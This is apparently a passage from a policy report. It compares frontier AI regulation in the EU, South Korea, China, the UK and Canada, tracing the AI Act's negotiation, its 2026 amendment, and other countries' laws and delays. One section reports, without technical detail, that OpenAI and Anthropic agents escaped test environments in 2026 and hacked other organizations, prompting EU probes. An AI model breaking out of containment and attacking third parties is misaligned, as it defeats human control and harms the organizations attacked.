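OpenAI released ChatGPT about a week before the Council settled its position in December 2022. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the original proposal, later said the sudden arrival of general-purpose AI created "enormous time pressure", as quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. The blog, which is hostile to the Act, describes lawmakers adding a new section to a nearly finished text.

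The drafts only partly support that account. The Council had been arguing over general-purpose AI for a year before ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT made the subject urgent, and Parliament responded with the strictest draft. Lawmakers also wanted to finish before the European elections of June 2024.

### The late resistance and the compromise

In 2022 France wrote the Council's strictest draft, but by late 2023 it was leading the opposition to binding rules, together with Germany and Italy. In between, three French researchers had founded Mistral AI in Paris, and it had quickly become Europe's best hope of competing with OpenAI. Germany had a smaller contender, Aleph Alpha. In October 2023 Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, said the Act could kill the French company.

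In November the three governments proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Parliament refused to leave the most powerful models to self-regulation, and the talks stalled. Spain, which chaired the Council, had until the end of December to broker a deal. Belgium, the next chair, would have had only a few weeks to reach one before the election campaign. The last negotiating session stretched over three days.

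The compromise created two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of openly released models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them and report incidents. Negotiators excluded models used only for internal research, a concession that became important in 2026.

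### Research on the 2023 concessions

Ronit Justo-Hanani's *The Politics of Artificial Intelligence Regulation and Governance Reform in the European Union* (2022) tested three explanations for EU digital reforms since 2017: economic competition, the structure of the EU's institutions, and the preferences of domestic actors. It used process tracing, which reconstructs a sequence of decisions and checks at each step whether the evidence fits a proposed cause. According to Wang's review of the literature, all three factors worked together. The article appeared before the dispute over foundation models, so it does not show which factor mattered most in 2023.

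Regine Paul studied the Act's origins through policy documents and expert interviews, according to the University of Bergen's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU’s landmark AI Act*. Paul's article presents risk-based regulation as a way to build a competitive common market for AI. On that reading, competitiveness was one of the Act's aims from the start.

Wang also used process tracing, dividing June 2022 to December 2023 into three stages and drawing on drafts, company position papers, lobbying records and news reports. A second method, congruence analysis, compared the predictions of rival explanations with what happened. Wang concludes that small European companies achieved what much larger American ones could not. Members of the European Parliament recorded 287 meetings about the Act in 2023. Google and Microsoft were among the most frequent visitors, while Mistral appears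 only three times. But Mistral could work through its own government, which had a vote in the Council. Wang also argues that officials found local companies more credible and more in line with the officials' own goal of technological independence.

The timing supports this, since the three governments hardened their position after Mistral got involved. But Wang also shows that the Council had postponed its duties in late 2022, before Mistral existed, after objections from Google, Microsoft and the US government, so the large companies had already had some success. In 2023 they wanted much the same result as Mistral, which makes their influence hard to separate from Mistral's. Parliament's register also doesn't cover meetings between a company and its national government, so it provides little evidence about the contacts that matter most to Wang's argument.

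The final text was much weaker than Parliament's position of June 2023, but it kept binding duties that three of the EU's largest countries had opposed a few weeks before it was agreed.

### From the compute threshold to incident reports

The Act, whose current text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months.

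The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The second condition matters because training can pass the threshold quickly. A cluster of 20,000 chips that would need about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations would pass 10^25 in about two weeks. Companies plan their computing in advance, so they should normally notify the Commission before training ends. The duty is therefore a compute-reporting rule like Biden's, but its threshold is ten times lower and it does not require reports on computing clusters.

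A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used. If the Commission disagrees, the provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardized methods, including red-team tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack

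These duties began on August 2, 2025, a year after the Act entered into force, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

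### The code of practice

The Act leaves many details open, such as what counts as an adequate evaluation, and the code of practice fills them in. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting researchers, companies and campaign groups, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025, more than two months late. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk, signatories agree to consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

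Signatories to the code write a safety framework and give the AI Office a report on each new model. They also use outside evaluators, with some exceptions. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health. Under California's law, a breach that hurts nobody normally does not have to be reported.

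OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate but does not guarantee it. The 2026 amendment describes the legal effect of such codes as "limited" and removes the Commission's power to give a code general validity throughout the EU. That power might have helped extend a code beyond its signatories.

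### The amending law of 2026

Pressure to loosen the Act grew after September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report that blamed part of Europe's economic weakness on restrictive and inconsistent regulation. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) cites the report's findings that 11 percent of EU companies used AI and that European AI companies attracted $8 billion in venture capital in 2023, compared with $68 billion for American ones.

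In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the duties for models began on schedule the next month. In September Draghi called for suspending the stage covering high-risk systems. On November 19 the Commission proposed to delay that stage and leave the duties for models unchanged.

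The Commission wanted the new start dates to depend on when technical standards were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. Lawmakers made those deadlines the fixed start dates. They had to adopt the change before August 2, 2026, when most of the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun.

The hardest dispute was about AI in regulated products. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that Parliament wanted to exempt all twelve product sectors from the Act's ordinary requirements. Most member states resisted, but German Chancellor Friedrich Merz lobbied other governments and the Commission in person, and France and Italy moved toward his position. On May 7, negotiators agreed to exempt only machinery, and the Commission must still write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law.

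Parliament approved the law in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) entered into force on July 27, six days before the deadline.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit, education and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
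| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on tools for making sexual images of people without consent | Not in the original Act | December 2, 2026 |

The AI Office gained exclusive authority over many AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect business premises in the EU, order companies to keep documents and give access to their systems, and make a company's promises binding. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for continuing violations. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*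 (2026) compares these powers to those of competition regulators.

The new powers apply to AI systems, which are the products built around models. The Commission relies on the original Act's powers over the models themselves. Both sets of powers often apply to the same companies, so the amendment gave regulators more ways to investigate frontier developers while reducing the burden on many other businesses.

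### Why the delay spared the model rules

The reason given in the law is that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell a company how to prove, for instance, that its hiring software is accurate enough. Many countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would supervise high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models already had the code of practice and a single supervisor in Brussels, so this explanation accounts well for the different treatment.

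The missing standards do not explain everything. The code of practice was also late, yet the Commission let the duties it covers begin three weeks after publication. Industry pressure better explains why lawmakers also exempted machinery and weakened the duty to train staff in using AI, since the missing standards required neither change.

That pressure was stronger because the high-risk rules affect far more companies. They apply to employers, banks, schools, hospitals and manufacturers across Europe, and Merz was defending businesses central to Germany's economy. The duties for the largest models fall mostly on a few American and Chinese developers. Similarly, Colorado delayed and then replaced a broad AI law while frontier laws spread elsewhere. But a small group of companies can also win concessions, as a few European ones did on the model rules in 2023. By 2026 Mistral had signed the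 code and had less to gain from reopening duties it had already agreed to meet.

New incidents cannot explain why the model duties survived. The Commission decided in November 2025 to leave them unchanged, five months before Anthropic announced Mythos, and lawmakers signed the amendment three days before the Hugging Face breach. An incident did influence the ban on tools for making sexual deepfakes, which the Commission had not proposed. Parliament and the member states added it after people used xAI's Grok to make such deepfakes in the winter of 2025–26.

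Changing an EU law requires many parties to agree, which helps explain why nobody repealed the Act. In the Council alone, at least 15 countries with 65 percent of the EU's population normally have to agree. Silicon Continent adds that officials who negotiated a law in minute detail are reluctant to admit it was a mistake. But these obstacles applied equally to both parts of the Act, so they cannot explain why lawmakers delayed only one.

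The approaching deadline changed the effect of the obstacles, because without an agreement the high-risk duties would have begun without standards. Even many supporters of the Act considered that unworkable, which helped opponents assemble the large coalition that Gravey and Jordan found missing from earlier attempts to cut EU environmental law. The model duties, by contrast, had already begun, so doing nothing kept them in force. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendment did not suspend or defer any duty that already applied.

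Missing standards therefore best explain the delay, while the number and importance of the companies affected explain why Merz and others sought more than extra time. The Commission's refusal in July 2025 to pause the model duties also mattered, because a pause would have left supporters of the duties defending rules that no company yet followed.

### Too timid or too deregulatory

Some critics wanted a much larger change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only bought time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. Caroli agrees that the core requirements are unchanged in substance, but considers the result a qualified success. Mazzini goes furthest, suggesting that the EU stop the Act and undo or substantially change the parts already in force.

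Silicon Continent argues for deeper cuts by noting that the United States produced 40 large models in 2024, China 15 and the EU three. Those figures can't show the effect of the model duties, because the duties began in August 2025. Fear of future rules may have discouraged some developers, but Europe's shortage of capital is an obvious alternative explanation for the EU's low count.

Six months before the Commission's proposal, Csernatoni warned that the EU was moving toward deregulation, which would weaken democratic oversight without removing the real obstacles: too little investment, fragmented markets and dependence on American cloud companies. The Commission had already shelved a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. Caroli reports that civil society groups opposed a clause in the 2026 amendment that lets more companies process sensitive personal data to detect bias.

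Both complaints fit the high-risk rules better than the rules for the largest models, which were not delayed. The sixteen-month delay to the high-risk rules is a real loss for people whom an algorithm might unfairly reject for a job or a loan, even if the requirements eventually apply in full.

### The first investigations

The Commission made early use of its powers after OpenAI and Anthropic agents escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organizations. In October it asked both companies how this had happened and whether any of the victims were based in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, wrote on December 6 that the Commission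 was still assessing the companies' answers.

The legal difficulty stems from the 2023 compromise. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and lawyers doubted that the Act covered these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument is easier to make about GPT-5.6 Sol than about the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face breach.

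OpenAI could also object to a fine because its models broke into Hugging Face on July 11, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Even if the Commission won, the case might cause political trouble for the EU, since Trump has accused it of using its technology laws to target American companies.

If the exemption covers everything a developer does before release, the Commission will have little power over models that companies test or use only internally. It could still demand better safeguards for models already on sale, but the next model to escape might not be on sale.

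## South Korea, China, the United Kingdom and Canada

Between 2022 and 2024, the governments of South Korea, China, the United Kingdom and Canada each adopted, proposed or promised rules for advanced AI. Of the four, only South Korea now has a law under which training compute determines which models must meet safety duties. The four countries' political systems differ from those of the US and the EU in ways that help test the explanations so far. Few institutions can block a British government with a large majority, a Canadian prime minister can cause every pending bill to lapse in a day, and China's leaders do not face competitive elections.

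### South Korea's law and the martial law crisis

On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and the National Assembly voted to end it within hours. The Assembly impeached Yoon on December 14, passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1 on December 26 and impeached the acting president the next day. MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026) notes that the ruling and opposition parties had agreed on the Act beforehand.

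South Korean legislators had done most of the work on the AI law before the martial law crisis. An earlier AI bill lapsed in May 2024, when the previous Assembly's four-year term ended. Members of the new Assembly then introduced 19 bills, which a committee merged into one text and approved on November 26, a week before martial law. Much of the text promotes the AI industry, which made it easy for both parties to support. In Kingdon's terms, the policy window was already open, because the policy option was ready and the politics were favorable. The crisis could easily have closed the window, but AI was one of the few subjects the parties were not fighting over.

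The Act left the compute threshold to a presidential decree, and the Ministry of Science and ICT chose 10^26 operations (Cooley, 2026). A company whose system exceeds the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, according to the legal publisher Chambers. It must also set up a process for monitoring and responding to incidents and report its results to the ministry.

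The draft decree, also summarized by Chambers, applied these duties only to systems that met further criteria beyond compute, set by public notice. The law firm Baker Botts reports that a draft of that notice gave companies three months to submit their first results after a system's status was confirmed. Companies would then report every year, within a month of a major change or new risk, and within seven days of a serious incident.

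When the Act took effect on January 22, 2026, officials acknowledged that no model in the world yet met the conditions. CSIS later counted three models above 10^26 operations, all released in 2025, so either the extra criteria excluded them or the ministry did not accept such estimates. Officials still presented the duties as a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). South Korea may have been the first to adopt them nationally, but the EU's duties had already applied for more than five months.

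### Fines, a new president and later amendments

The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $22,000, while California's SB 53 allows fines 45 times as large. Under the Korean law, a company that neglects its safety duties owes a fine only if it disobeys a ministry order to correct the problem.

Some companies nevertheless wanted more time. In December 2025 the ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement and a temporary suspension of fines, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The suspension lasts at least a year, so fines cannot begin before January 2027. The ministry weakened the law without another vote in the Assembly. Because the fines are small and no model was yet covered, the suspension probably mattered more to companies with other duties under the Act, such as labeling AI-generated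 images.

Lee Jae-myung of the opposition Democratic Party won the presidency in June 2025, after the Constitutional Court had removed Yoon. Lee's party already had a majority in the Assembly and had voted for the Act, so he had little reason to attack it. His government kept the Act's start date and the previous government's approach. The previous government's science minister had promised minimal regulation in April 2025, according to the US International Trade Administration, and Lee's government repeated the promise in its draft decree that September, as Jeon (2025) noted in *A Closer Look At Korea's Foundational AI Act*.

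Lee's government changed its AI spending more than its AI rules. In June 2025 it launched a competition to build Korean models that perform about 95 percent as well as the world's best. After Anthropic announced Mythos, officials decided this target was too modest. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* reports that the proposed 2027 budget includes 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, for a separate frontier program. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so the program could pay for many. The government may therefore fund the first Korean model subject to its own safety duties, which would give it a reason to enforce them leniently.

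Lawmakers have meanwhile proposed stricter rules. Members introduced nine bills to amend the Act between June 22 and August 3, 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One, from the conservative lawmaker Kim Sung-won, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another, from a Democratic Party member, would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Like the original Act, the stricter proposals came from both main parties.

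South Korea's government has been less eager to add duties. On November 6 its national AI strategy committee decided that ministries should normally amend existing laws instead of writing new ones, and clarify companies' obligations instead of increasing them. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reports several exceptions. Ministers would first consider separate laws for defense and national security, which the AI Basic Act does not cover, and might also write one for AI data centers. They would legislate quickly if AI misuse threatened people's lives or basic rights and current law could not deal with it. The committee was responding partly to the number of bills. Assembly members had introduced 477 that mentioned AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four years.

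### What China tests before a chatbot's release

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. In July, it and six other agencies issued the final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services without a vote by the legislature, and the measures took effect on August 15.

China's final measures on generative AI were milder than the draft. The draft would have made companies responsible for the truthfulness of their training data, while the final text requires them to take effective steps to improve it and exempts organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Its signatories included the ministries responsible for industry and science and the main economic planning body, so concern about growth probably contributed to the changes. Outsiders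 cannot confirm this, because Chinese ministries bargain mostly in private.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, a company tests its own service and sends the results, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there run their own tests before passing the application to the national office. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

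A February 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee sets out what companies should test. It lists 31 risks, including discrimination, stolen trade secrets, violations of privacy, and content that undermines "core socialist values." The main tests have numerical pass marks.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96 percent acceptable |
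| Answers to test questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions it should answer, some on sensitive subjects | 300 questions | At most 5 percent refused |

A service can therefore pass even if 100 of 1,000 sampled answers are unacceptable. That may be reasonable for insults or political errors, where officials care about how often something goes wrong, but it would be a poor standard for instructions for making biological weapons, where one usable answer could be disastrous.

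Chinese regulators mainly check what the finished product will say to an ordinary user, whereas tests for catastrophic risk examine what a model is able to do. CAISI, for example, often tests models with their safeguards reduced. A model could pass the Chinese checks by refusing every dangerous request, even if someone who removed its safeguards could use it to attack a power grid. The Chinese rules also do not cover models that a company uses only internally, a gap that exists in the EU for other reasons.

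The Chinese requirement is stronger than any US frontier law in one respect, since a company needs the regulator's approval before it opens a covered service to the public. Other governments can require such approval without copying China's list of forbidden content.

### China's missing AI law and its frontier standards

China's cabinet, the State Council, included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. The national legislature's 2025 plan mentioned only legislation on the healthy development of AI. Officials have not fully explained the change.

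Chinese officials seem to have avoided a single national AI law because it might slow companies down while they were competing with American ones, particularly after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. Narrow measures are also easier to revise. An agency can amend its own rules on chatbots in months, while a national law would force ministries to settle their disagreements in one text. Officials did have drafts to work from, since groups of Chinese legal scholars had published two by early 2024. The leadership also remained concerned about AI risks. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for faster work on laws, monitoring and emergency response.

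Herweg and colleagues expect a proposal's fate in an autocracy to depend on whether specialists think the leader will approve it. Xi's speech is hard to use as evidence for this because he supported legislation without saying whether one comprehensive law was needed. If such a law had passed, an observer could have cited the same words to explain why.

China has added frontier risks to its standards and policy documents. In September 2025 the cybersecurity standards committee published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers the misuse of AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the loss of human control over AI. It suggests grading risks by a system's use, capability and scale. Two months earlier, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework closer to those of Western developers. It defines "red lines" that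 a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

These frameworks are voluntary. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 put AI risk monitoring and safety supervision into national law for the first time, but only as general goals for the state. The binding duty to pass a test before release still comes from the 2023 measures, and the test mostly covers content. China could quickly make frontier testing compulsory by adding it to the assessment companies already undergo, since the forms, officials and power to refuse are in place.

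### The UK's missing bill

The British Labour Party won the election of July 2024 after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models," as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). In that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, the new government said it would seek to establish such rules. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, a draft was due by the end of 2024. Neither the draft nor a later promised consultation appeared.

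Ministers had a workable option in the original plan, a narrow bill requiring companies to submit their models for testing by the government's AI Safety Institute, which the previous Conservative government had founded in 2023. Leading companies had already agreed to such testing voluntarily. In December 2024, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues argued in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* that the government should act while few other countries had rules, because a well-designed British law could become a model abroad. They advised it to rely on trusted foreign regulators where possible but keep the power to intervene in an emergency. Within two years, California, New York and Illinois had passed their own laws.

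The British government also faced few political obstacles. Labour had a majority of more than 170 in the House of Commons, and the House of Lords can delay a government bill but rarely stop it. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 88 percent of people in Britain wanted the government to be able to halt the use of a seriously risky AI product. Veto points and public opinion therefore cannot explain the delay.

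The British government's wish to stay close to Washington explains the delay to its AI bill better. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reported in June 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, now planned a comprehensive bill for the next parliamentary session that would also cover copyright. Including copyright made the bill harder to pass. A bill on model testing would have affected a few companies, but the broader one involved one of the country's most organized industries, and musicians and other artists were already fighting the government over whether companies could train AI on their work without permission.

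In September 2025 Britain and the US signed a technology agreement, and American companies announced £31 billion in investment alongside it. This gave ministers a reason to avoid offending the US government. Most of the companies a British law would cover are also American, so Britain would depend on them to keep offering their best models there.

Kyle had renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. He said it would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, not on bias or free speech. The new name brought Britain's language closer to Washington's, but most of the institute's work on dangerous capabilities continued. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has a budget of about $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British institute's, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI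 tipping point*.

### A new prime minister and more pressure

Kyle's comprehensive bill did not appear either. The King's Speech of May 13, 2026, covered cybersecurity, digital identity and facial recognition but contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). DLA Piper (2026) noted that the government had put AI provisions into other bills instead, including one that would let businesses test new products under relaxed rules.

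Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour leader and prime minister in July without a general election. The Hugging Face breach and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic increased the pressure on Burnham to regulate. On September 8 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and use of artificial superintelligence, and more than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, soon signed a letter supporting it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government thought the bill was the wrong approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* pointed out that bills from individual members seldom become law without government support.

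Ministers struggled to explain their position. At the party conference that autumn, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that copyright law and a shortage of energy and data centers already prevented anyone from building superintelligence in Britain. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A lawyer cited by Breese replied that Narayan was overstating the law, because developers who train on unlicensed material risk being sued by its owners but are not forbidden to do so.

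By October 12 Narayan's tone had changed. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans announced with the speech gave regulators no new powers, set no dates and placed no duties on developers. The same article reports that the AI Security Institute had "once again" received access to major US models before release, which suggests that its access had lapsed.

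In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs identified ten gaps that a law would have to fill. There are, for example, no legal powers to examine models, no compulsory incident reports and no authority to stop a release. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model nor action when the institute and a company disagree about the model's safety. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session, enforced by a regulator separate from the institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The institute could then keep working with companies as a scientific partner while the regulator penalized them.

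Later that month a cyberattack disabled services at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not established who they were. On November 30 he told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and might soon improve itself without human direction. Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* credited the attack and a warning letter from the AI Security Institute with changing the priorities of Burnham, who had treated AI as a side issue.

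Burnham responded mainly with diplomacy. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes four guardrails for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact," which Burnham hopes to conclude while Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The guardrails include human control of AI and independent checks on developers. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI and asked companies to cooperate with the institute, but did not announce a frontier AI bill. A separate cybersecurity bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks on them within 24 hours, but would not extend that duty to the developer of a model used in an attack.

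An international agreement would address the worry that Britain might lose investment by acting alone. But it would probably restrain the leading companies only if the US took part, and in September Trump rejected the need for international guardrails. By early December 2026 the British government had still not introduced the law that Labour promised in 2024, mainly because it was unwilling to regulate before the US did. It already had a parliamentary majority and a worked-out list of powers, and the issue was getting new attention.

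### The end of Canada's AI bill

In June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27, which would also have replaced a privacy law nearly 25 years old (Fasken, 2025). AIDA was a general AI law that would have regulated "high-impact" systems in commerce, but it left the government to define that term later. After ChatGPT's release, the industry minister proposed separate duties for general-purpose systems, but the bill never had a compute threshold.

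Critics objected to AIDA's vague scope, a consultation that had excluded many of those affected, and the lack of an independent regulator, according to Attard-Frost (2025). The official who enforced the rules would have reported to the same minister who promoted the AI industry. AIDA was also the last part of a bill that contained contested privacy provisions, so disagreements over privacy delayed the AI rules too.

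On January 6, 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Canada's Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed every bill that had not passed both chambers. Bill C-27 died this way, without a vote against it or a veto. A committee was still examining it clause by clause after two and a half years, according to the AI Governance Tracker's *Parliament prorogued*.

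After prorogation, Canada's House of Commons can agree to restore a government bill at the stage it had reached, if the new session is in the same Parliament. But Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau as Liberal leader and prime minister in March, called an election on March 23, the day before Parliament was due to return. The election ended that Parliament, so a new government would have had to reintroduce the bill from the beginning.

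Carney won and chose not to do so. The first minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said Canada should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. *Sixteen Months After AIDA Died* (Hamamoto, 2026) quotes the slogan "light, tight, right" for the new approach. Carney has since launched a national strategy called "AI for All." According to the AI Governance Tracker, the government's Bill C-34 would regulate AI chatbots directly by imposing a duty to act responsibly. The bill is mainly about online safety and would set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, so it would not replace AIDA as a general AI law.

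Some Canadian AI policy continued without AIDA. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What’s Next After AIDA?* cites the federal government's rules for its own use of AI and an Ontario law covering public bodies. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which Trudeau's government had opened in November 2024, also continued because it did not depend on the bill. But none of these requires a frontier developer to report a training run or test a model for catastrophic risks.

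### What changed when leaders changed

| Country | Change of leadership | What followed | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Lee replaced Yoon in June 2025 | More public money for frontier models | The AI Basic Act and the promise of minimal regulation |
| China | None | The AI law left the 2025 plan anyway | Assessment and registration of public services |
| United Kingdom | Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024; Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 | A promise of binding rules, then an international campaign | Voluntary testing |
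| Canada | Carney replaced Trudeau in March 2025 | The government did not revive AIDA | The AI Safety Institute |

Canada's AIDA ended with the change of leader from Trudeau to Carney. Both are Liberals, so party programs explain little here. The bill died because of the parliamentary calendar, and it was not revived because Carney did not want to bring it back. South Korea's first AI bill also lapsed, in May 2024, but the new Assembly passed a law seven months later because members of both main parties still wanted one.

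South Korea is the only one of the four in which a new leader inherited a law with frontier safety duties. Lee kept it, while Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. They differed partly because Lee could not have repealed the Act alone. His party could have used its majority in the Assembly to repeal or postpone it, but its members had voted for the Act and the duties cost companies very little, so they had no strong reason to try. The case therefore doesn't show whether the Act would have survived a president who wanted to repeal it.

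The change of government that best explains Britain's delay in regulating AI took place in the United States. Labour won power promising to regulate, but retreated after Trump returned to office. Replacing Starmer with Burnham did not bring the bill back. Even after the November cyberattack, Burnham turned first to other governments.

China and the US both changed AI policy without a change of leader. Under Xi, Chinese officials softened the generative AI measures within three months in 2023 and dropped the general law in 2025. Trump moved in the opposite direction in 2026, when he reversed course and returned to model testing. Competition with the US helps explain China's caution, and a new American model prompted Trump's reversal.
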